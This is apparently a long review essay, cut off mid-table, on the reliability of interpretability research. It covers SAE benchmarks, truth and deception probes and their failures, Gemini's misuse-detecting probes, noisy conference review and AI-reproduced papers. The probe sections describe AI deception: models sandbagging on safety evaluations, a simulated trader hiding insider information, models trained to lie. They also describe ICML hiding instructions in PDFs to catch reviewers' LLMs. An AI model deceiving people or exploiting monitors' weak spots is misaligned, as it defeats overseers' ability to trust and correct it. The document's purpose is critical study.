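Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration in May 2024 persuaded many researchers that SAEs were a promising way to steer models, but it included no comparison with telling Claude to talk about the bridge. Eight months later, the benchmark *AxBench* made this kind of comparison on smaller models, and SAEs performed much worse than prompting. Without shared tests, an appealing claim can remain accepted for a long time, particularly if it comes from a famous laboratory. *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables inside language models, aims to provide lasting standards for the same reason. A benchmark also gives unknown researchers a way to get attention for a better method.

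The opposing argument is that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on what they want to measure. An image classifier's accuracy on labelled photographs is close to what its users want, so a method that raises it is usually better. Nobody has the correct labels for the inside of a language model, and artificial networks with known workings may not resemble real ones. Any score is therefore a proxy, and relying on it favours small changes to familiar methods over new questions that no benchmark covers. Chanin accepts much of this criticism of the current scores but wants better benchmarks, with more datasets and less noise, rather than fewer.

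A noisy benchmark is more useful for detecting large differences than small ones. In Chanin's audit, different measures' rankings of four very different SAEs were moderately correlated (0.44 on average), but their rankings of four similar SAEs were barely correlated (0.08). A rough test is enough to check whether SAEs steer better than prompts when one scores five times as high as the other. Most papers on new SAE designs claim much smaller differences, which need repeated training runs and a fresh test of the best-scoring design.

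## Probes for hidden knowledge and deception

Benchmarks for SAE features are hard to build because nobody has the correct labels for those features. Probes are easier to score because researchers train them on labelled examples and can measure their accuracy on held-out examples.

Even an accurate probe may read information that the model does not use, because training changes only the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them. Following the philosopher Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann call a pattern of activations a belief only if the model uses the pattern and the pattern can be wrong.

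A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the label in the researchers' data. This problem affects the prominent claims that probes can find what a model knows and detect when it deceives.

### Finding knowledge without labels

People cannot provide labels for questions they cannot answer themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true, and recorded a language model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply tell the two words apart.

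They then trained a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula does not include the right answer or determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which means its accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

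They argued that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for favouring one option, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The most interesting result for safety came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions to induce further mistakes. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed above 82%. The prompts did not have this effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can recover knowledge a model fails to express comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

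### Probes that found bananas

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss cannot distinguish knowledge from other features. If the questions are split into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss when it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" 0 throughout the first group, and the reverse throughout the second. The proof does not show that a linear probe can represent every such rule, or which one it will learn, so they also ran experiments.

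In one experiment, the probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra word, but with it their accuracy fell to chance, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. Whether a CCS probe did this depended only on its random starting values.

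A more realistic version added a character's randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Real text often contains other people's opinions, so a similar mistake could occur without anyone planting it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly what the probes detected, since a probe might only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt.

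The consistency loss may not have been responsible for the method's successes. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that does not use logical consistency, finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than chance would explain. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons showing that the technique was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original paper's results.

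Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. At two of the three layers tested, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of at least 0.97 and those with one an average of at most 0.04. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. This was a hard test for CCS, because its accuracy in the original study was just 62% on the only model of this type.

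Training probes on labeled statements did not solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about several topics and tested on a topic left out of training. The rebuilt probes were 81–83% accurate on unseen scientific facts but 37–41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that responds to familiar combinations of words and ignores "not" would get most negated sentences wrong. Adding the original facts and another set of negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

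More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can isolate truth. Researchers can only use statements they can label, and among those, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are commonly believed or easy to verify online. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix a similar problem in CCS. Burns and colleagues' subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

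The original researchers could have run most of these checks. Adding a word to a prompt or negating a sentence takes almost no effort, and the comparison with principal component analysis was in their own data. Incentives may explain why the paper attributed its success to logical consistency, but not why nobody has found a reliable way to separate truth from its close correlates.

### A probe for deception

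Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, looked for the intention to deceive rather than for falsehood. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then gave it the same statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...", and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They used only activations from before the end of the statement, so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true.

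They tested the probe on quite different material, including a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The AUC was above 0.96. On a set of role-playing scenarios, the reported detection rate was at least 96% at a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. These results are much stronger evidence than a good score on additional factual statements would be.

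*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and could match the reported 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, so rerunning that code would have reproduced the figure. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. When the threshold was set on whole answers, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be higher, since it catches less, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary answers used to set it.

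Natarajan and colleagues tried the same design on ten deception datasets with the smaller model Gemma 2 9B. The AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model had to mislead someone, to 0.374, on a dataset that pressures models to contradict known facts. An AUC below 0.5 means honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

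The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, had investigated the same weakness in an older detector. According to Natarajan and colleagues, that detector caught most lies but mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

Training with different instructions produced very different probes. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect intent rather than content. They may instead detect traces of the instruction itself, which would also make its wording matter most.

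Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Picking the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but they picked using the test results, which is the same problem as reporting the best of ten SAE designs. To check whether the gain was real, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe ranked first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the gain is real. A single probe chosen in advance for all ten datasets reached only 0.721.

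### Giveaway words and doubtful labels

Researchers usually get a model to lie by asking it to. The request, or the model's own comments on it, can then show in the text that the model is lying, and a probe may score well by detecting words about deception. Even without such words, deceptive text may differ in style. The arguments that Boxo and colleagues used to train their probes, for example, could have differed from honest ones in wording as well as in intent. A simple check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. If the probe does no better, it may not have detected anything beyond the words.

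*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out a related problem with labels taken from a model's written reasoning. All the examples labelled deceptive will contain an explicit statement of the plan, and any deception the model doesn't write about will be labelled honest. Such data cannot show whether a probe would catch a model that doesn't write down its plan.

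Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that many existing examples of model deception are really deception. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, but it may have learned only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Its answer included stage directions about its posture and gaze, which suggests that it was writing fiction. The benchmark would label the answer dishonest, although playing a character who lies does not deceive anyone.

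A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. If Gemini accepts the claim, it is mistaken when it says "I am Qwen", not lying. Chughtai, one of the critics, also helped develop the 2025 deception probe.

Cooney and colleagues found signs of mislabelling in a dataset that pressures models to avoid helping with a biological weapon. The dataset counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in a harmless context. A language model used as a checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, though the checker makes mistakes too. With labels like these, even a perfect lie detector would get a poor score, but Cooney and colleagues do not know how much the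 errors affect published results.

Even accurate lie detection would not be enough, because a model can mislead without saying anything false, which leaves a probe for falsehood nothing to detect. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some of them reliably misled in this way.

### Lies that come from training

Safety researchers worry most about deception that would come from a model's training rather than from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues built 13 test models by training two versions of Qwen to hide something. One kind assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the answer was false. They also confirmed that some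 of the hidden beliefs carried over to new tasks.

They compared detectors on these models and on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
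| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| New probe, applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 2025 design does no better than chance by balanced accuracy, but it does by AUC. It still tends to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary answers, no longer separates them. Training may not have caused this failure, because the probe's balanced accuracy was also 0.5 when the researchers used a prompt to produce the same lies about gender. The probe seems to miss this kind of lie however it arises. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, so training probably did make the lies harder for it to detect.

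A language model that read the test models' reasoning scored highest on trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers had used that reasoning to select the lies. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weak signal could still help in a wider audit. Their results on prompted lies were more encouraging, and detection tended to improve with model capability across 31 models.

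Researchers have started to test directly whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of lies, but the data are limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on one kind of lie and tests them on three others. Only one of its four models has data for all three. Two of the three involve pressure over harmful requests, the kind of setting in which Cooney and colleagues found doubtful labels.

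### Probes that monitor requests

Probes have a better record when what they detect is in the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, but the first ones relied too much on giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial", so the researchers removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

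Researchers tested probes for detecting high-stakes conversations on six outside datasets, most of them with text from real people. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. When the false alarm rate was limited to 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved their performance considerably.

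GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped the conversations it labelled ambiguous, which made the test easier than real monitoring in that respect. But they checked some of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them. People can check whether a medical question is risky by reading it, but they can't check a model's intentions by reading its answer.

Google now uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* explains that early versions failed on long inputs because a basic probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of attack instructions score 5 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.94, and the probe misses the attack. One of the new designs uses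 the highest scores instead of an average, so harmless text cannot dilute them.

The Google researchers also made their test differ from their training data by including long prompts, known jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks only in the test. Their best system uses the probe for the clear cases and sends the uncertain 8% to a language model. This gave a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars. None of this did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

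### Test scores and unfamiliar cases

The simplest way to test a probe is to set aside part of a dataset at random. Burns and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest, though they also checked whether probes carried over between tasks. A random split guards against memorising the training examples, but any giveaway word or labelling error will be in both parts, so the result can be misleading. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same deception dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets, while the standard probe, which had seen none of them, averaged 0.689.

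A paper can meet the usual standard with the first number, but someone who wants to monitor a model needs something closer to the second. Many papers go further than a random split. Azaria and Mitchell tested on new topics, for example, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested on new scenarios. But researchers choose which unfamiliar cases to include, and Levy notes that validation on closely related datasets is common. Conferences do publish harder tests. ICML accepted the study by Natarajan and colleagues, and one of its 2025 workshops included a talk on McKenzie and colleagues' probes and a poster that benchmarked deception probes.

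A safety team using a probe also has to choose an alarm threshold, which a high AUC does not supply. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and a probe catches 73% of them with false alarms on 1% of the rest. It will raise 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 93% of its alarms will be wrong. That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a more thorough check, but not if it blocks a user. The team cannot tell the 27 missed conversations from honest ones that raised no alarm, so it can estimate their number only from test cases that resemble the deception that actually occurs.

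## What conference review selects for

Reviewers of a paper on probes decide whether a random split of one dataset is an adequate test, and researchers plan their experiments accordingly. ICLR explains in a post on its 2027 submission rules that reviewers judge correctness and significance. A paper is correct if convincing evidence supports its main claims, and significant if its finding is "new, unexpected, and important". ICLR describes correctness as mostly objective but sometimes very laborious to check, and significance as entirely subjective. A reviewer who is short of time can therefore form an opinion on significance much more easily than on correctness.

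### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers they both reviewed, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and a second committee would have rejected 51% of the accepted papers.

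The decisions were still better than random. In 2021, each committee accepted roughly 23% of the papers, and two committees choosing 23% at random would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other had about a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% when the first rejected it. Committees seem to agree fairly well on which papers are weak but not on which are best. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they returned to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among rejected papers, higher review scores went with more citations, but among accepted papers, scores and citations were unrelated.

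When review is this noisy, resubmitting a rejected paper makes sense. A middling paper with a 25% chance at each conference has a 58% chance of getting in within three attempts, if the decisions are independent. ICLR's next decisions arrive on 9 December, and ICML's last deadline was 28 January, so authors may need to wait only weeks before resubmitting. Running another control experiment could take longer and improve the paper's chances less.

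Two committees can also agree about a paper and both miss its main error. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

### More papers than reviewers

Reviewers also have far more to read than they did a few years ago. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. ICLR received 11,603 in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, and its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%. The main workshop on mechanistic interpretability grew even faster, from 143 submissions in 2024 to 801 in 2026.

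ICLR does not appear to have published an official submission total for 2027. Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000 in an October social media post. A screenshot in the post lists 55,972 submissions for 2026, almost three times the official number, but this is probably a running total since 2013. If 60,000 is roughly right, submissions tripled in a year. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for the 2026 conference, or about four each. At the same rates, 60,000 submissions would need about 55,000 reviewers.

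The field's growth explains part of the increase, but ICLR also blames AI tools that can produce something resembling a paper for users who cannot check its claims. It adds that competition for jobs makes even established researchers feel pressure to use these tools to produce more papers. Its post cites the term "slopterpretability", which the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, use for one product of such tools. ICML has complained of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on the same theme.

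Conferences and journals have responded by limiting submissions. For 2027, ICLR allowed each author at most 20 submissions, of which at most one could lack an author qualified to review. About 20% of the 2026 submissions lacked a qualified author, and ICLR accepted these at about half the rate of papers by members of its programme committee. In June 2026, TMLR, a machine-learning journal, announced yearly quotas for each author. These limits reduce the reward for volume, but they do not give reviewers more time to check each paper.

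### Reviewers who use AI

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned it. The permissive policy let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess its strengths and weaknesses or draft a review. Authors had agreed to the permissive policy for 16,877 papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these to the conservative policy, and Kim and colleagues compared the two groups.

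The choice of policy hardly affected decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. With this many papers, the true effect on the acceptance rate is unlikely to exceed three percentage points. In a second comparison, of 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, the average difference in score was 0.002. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated these reviews slightly higher, but half of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length.

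In an anonymous survey after the review process had ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban on language models admitted using one, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The real rates may be higher, because most reviewers did not answer and the survey excluded those whom ICML had already caught. ICML had caught them by hiding instructions in the PDFs for language models to include two unusual phrases in their output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers without review because their authors included 398 reviewers who had broken the rules.

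The trial measured the effect of a policy that many people ignored, which may differ from the effect of AI-written reviews. Even among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban on AI use, a text detector classed only 48% of reviews as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. Such detectors can mistake polished human writing for AI text.

Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers may be too generous. At the 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, 24 papers that a detector classed as heavily AI-generated had at least one review classed as AI-written and one classed as human-written. The AI-written reviews' recommendations for these papers were 1.38 points higher on average. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference. Four models accepted nearly every paper,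 and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Newer models may be stricter, and the 24 workshop papers are a small sample. But if reviewers let a lenient model judge papers for them, authors have less reason to run difficult checks.

### How a literature fills with false positives

In 2005, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that most published findings in a field can be false even without fraud. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 10% are true. Their experiments have 80% power, meaning that they detect a true effect 80% of the time, so they confirm 80 of the 100 true ideas. The false-positive rate is 5%, so 45 of the 900 false ideas also appear to work. Of the 125 positive findings, 80 are true, or 64%. In general,

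share true = (power × t) / (power × t + f × (1 − t))

where *t* is the proportion of tested ideas that are true and *f* is the false-positive rate.

Analytic flexibility raises *f*. If a researcher tests a false idea with seven independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. At that rate, 270 false ideas appear to work, and only 80 of the 350 positive findings (23%) are true. The extra analyses also help to detect true ideas, but even perfect power would raise the share of true findings only to 27%. Probes at seven neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so they are not seven independent analyses, but researchers often have hundreds of combinations to choose from.

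A deadline also affects when researchers stop. Someone who gets a null result a week before the deadline has a reason to try another layer or dataset, while someone who gets a positive result has a reason to stop and write it up. Some authors appear to write up results before they have them. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found ICLR 2027 submissions whose own text described some results as placeholders to be replaced with real measurements before submission. Shah warns that this does not establish intent or show whether AI was involved.

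The preference for unexpected findings lowers *t*, because surprising ideas are, on average, less likely to be true. If only 2% of 1,000 tested ideas are true, testing them with even a strict 5% false-positive rate produces 16 true findings and 49 false ones. This is about as damaging as the seven analyses.

| Ideas that are true | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share true |
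|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10% | 30% | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 30% | 16 | 294 | 5% |

Publication bias then hides the evidence that would alert readers. In the first row, researchers also get 875 negative results and may never publish most of them. If ten groups test the same false idea with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result, and readers may see only that result.

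Replication would remove many of the errors, but reviewers score it poorly for novelty. If other researchers repeated all 350 positive experiments in the second row with new data and a fixed analysis, so that the false-positive rate was 5%, about 64 true findings and 14 false ones would replicate. The share that is true would rise from 23% to 83%. If they were as flexible in their analysis as the original researchers, the share would rise only to 44%.

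### Where the arithmetic fits badly

Nobody has measured *t* or *f* for interpretability, and for many papers neither number has a clear meaning. The calculation assumes that researchers state a hypothesis, test it and get a yes or a no. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder and describes its features may not have a hypothesis at all. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name is hard to call true or false because it only partly explains the model's behaviour. The calculation also leaves out claims that overstate their evidence, which Joshi and colleagues studied.

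Tests with null models give the closest equivalent to a false-positive rate. If a method finds convincing structure in random networks as often as in trained ones, then *f* equals the power, and the formula reduces to *t*. An idea with a 10% chance of being true before the experiment still has a 10% chance after a positive result. Guided backpropagation came close to this when it produced the same picture of a child's hand for a trained network and a random one. Correcting for the number of analyses would not have helped, because the method gave a misleading picture the first time anyone ran it. Only a control could have exposed the problem, and researchers with no interest in publishing can also fail to think of the right one.

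The arithmetic applies better to probes, because a claim that a probe detects deception can be tested on labelled examples. Researchers also have many chances to find a good score when they choose the layer, threshold and dataset. Even with probes, though, a word in the data that gives away the label can produce a high score on every attempt, without luck or selective reporting.

### Direct evidence of publication bias

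*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) starts from the observation that, in studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of patients rises. This is odd because more data should make a properly trained classifier better, or at least no worse.

Selective publication could produce this pattern. Suppose a method is 70% accurate, and teams publish only if they measure at least 75%. With 40 test patients, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the teams will pass the threshold, and their published results will average 79%. With 1,000 patients, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, so almost no team will pass by luck, and any that does will probably publish a result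 closer to the true 70%.

Saidi and colleagues built a statistical model that includes both this kind of threshold and overfitting, which occurs when researchers adjust a classifier until it suits one test set. They used the model to estimate how accurate each type of diagnosis could become with unlimited data, then compared the estimates with large studies published later.

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Large study | Patients and controls |
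|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84–0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70–0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

The large studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fell within the intervals. The autism study fell well below its interval, so the correction may have been too small there, or the model may not suit that literature. The model assumes that all the classifiers in a field follow one learning curve. Larger studies often combine data from different hospitals and scanners and include more varied patients, which makes the task harder and could lower accuracy. The evidence is consistent with publication bias but does not prove that it caused the decline.

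No comparable measurement appears to exist for machine-learning conferences, let alone for interpretability. ICLR's records would allow a partial one, because the conference publishes both accepted and rejected papers with their reviews. Someone could mark which interpretability submissions report negative results and check whether reviewers scored those lower than positive papers of similar quality. This would still miss experiments that researchers dropped before writing a paper, which may be where most of the bias arises.

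Interpretability researchers have also complained that careful work is hard to publish at all. In an online discussion when conferences received few mechanistic papers, one researcher argued that rigorous reverse-engineering of a network is hard, often gives qualitative results and does not suit a format built around benchmarks. Reviewers also lacked agreed methods for judging the work. Even a student who does not care about publications may have a supervisor or co-authors who do, and a responsible supervisor might steer the student towards an easier topic. The researcher was unsure how much this explained. If the argument was right, conferences influenced which questions academics studied before anyone had a result to exaggerate. The people who did mechanistic work anyway would then have cared less than most about conference publications, yet some of their findings proved fragile too.

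### Whether incentives are the cause

ICLR's remarks about jobs and ICML's about thin slicing are good evidence that incentives affect how many papers researchers write, but weaker evidence that incentives make the findings unreliable. A researcher under pressure could split one sound result into four papers, which would waste reviewers' time without adding any false claims.

The main evidence that publication incentives make interpretability claims less reliable is that researchers did not run or report easy checks, such as adding a random word to a prompt or scoring the same SAE several times. A bad result could have kept them from publishing. But habit or oversight could also explain the omissions, and the published record rarely shows which explanation is right. A stronger test would compare researchers who worked on the same problem with the same methods but differed in how much they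 had to gain from a result.

A preference for novelty also rewards people who overturn a popular result. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS treats new insights from evaluating existing methods as no less valuable than new methods, and conferences have accepted many of the critiques described in earlier sections. Burns and colleagues published their method for finding hidden knowledge in 2022, and by the end of 2023 two groups had already criticized it. If conferences rewarded only positive claims, fewer people would have spent months on such critiques.

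Critics also have reasons to exaggerate. A critic who tries seven ways to break a method and reports only the one that works may have found a fault that hardly matters. Korznikov and colleagues stated their case against SAEs more strongly in the abstract than their full results supported. A paper confirming that a known method works as described gains little from a preference for discoveries or for refutations. The published record may therefore contain too many breakthroughs and refutations, and too few of the confirmations that would show which claims are safe to rely on.

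Work that never went through conference review has had similar problems. For example, Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration did not include a comparison with prompting. This is evidence against conference reviewers being the main cause. It is weaker evidence about incentives in general, because a company also benefits from attention, recruits and a reputation for understanding its models. However, the warnings that Anthropic's researchers published with their results are hard to explain by self-interest alone. Researchers may also post online some of the null results that conferences miss, as Google DeepMind did with its results on SAEs, although nobody has counted how many.

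No study has isolated the effect of incentives, but the ICML trial shows that a conference can randomise its review policies across thousands of papers. An organiser could ask reviewers of a random half of the interpretability submissions to ignore novelty, then pay an independent team to replicate a random sample of the accepted papers from each half. If papers accepted without regard to novelty replicated more often, reviewers' preference for novelty would be part of the reason that published claims fail to replicate. Such a trial would measure only how reviewers choose among finished papers. Researchers decide which experiments to run months earlier, so testing whether the new rule changes those decisions would require a conference to announce it well in advance and keep it for several years.

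## Large-scale attempts to reproduce conference papers

A trial of that kind would require checking hundreds of papers, which until recently was far more work than volunteers could do. In 2026, several groups used AI agents to read each paper, run or inspect its code, and compare the results with the published ones. The headline success rates range from 8% to 100%, largely because the groups counted different things.

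### Three large efforts

The largest attempt, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), was a public challenge that ran from 15 July to 2 August. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, organised it with alphaXiv, which makes a tool for reproducing papers with agents. Participants picked papers accepted at ICML 2026 and used coding agents to test the papers' main claims. The agents' instructions, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told them to try even if the original researchers had released no code, and to label any reduced-scale test as a "toy". Each attempt at a paper produced a public logbook, and a language model graded every claim in it as verified, falsified, toy or inconclusive.

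*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) counted as fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Many other claims remained inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too small. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective that differed between paper and code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes inputs the same length. Some original authors confirmed the findings and began corrections.

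SAI, which the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan co-founded, chose a more selective sample, the 168 papers that ICML 2026 picked for oral presentation (about 0.7% of submissions). Its system downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions, without explaining the extra one. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of the 105, and more than 80% in 8.

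Many of the problems were mundane, such as missing files and code that would not run. Four papers depended on models that had since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Others were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Agents save labour, but a complete rerun would still require paying for computing. At Google Cloud's public prices, SAI estimated a median cost of about $8,900 per paper, with 17 papers costing more than $100,000 and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million.

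Auditing a paper's code takes fewer resources than repeating all its experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took this approach in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, using a random sample of 100 empirical papers from the conference's main track. Their system, AuditOwl, looks for the code behind each reported result and checks whether it does what the paper describes. A second pass then tries to refute each finding. AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 papers and raised 609 discrepancies in them, a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of these as high or medium severity. Most concerned missing code or mismatches between the paper and the code. It found code for every traced result in only 8% of papers.

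Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of AuditOwl's findings. They judged two incorrect and another ten correct but trivial. The system therefore seems to raise few false alarms, although this check does not measure how many problems it misses.

### Why the rates differ

| Effort | Papers | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face challenge | 2,226, chosen by participants | At least one claim verified | 51% |
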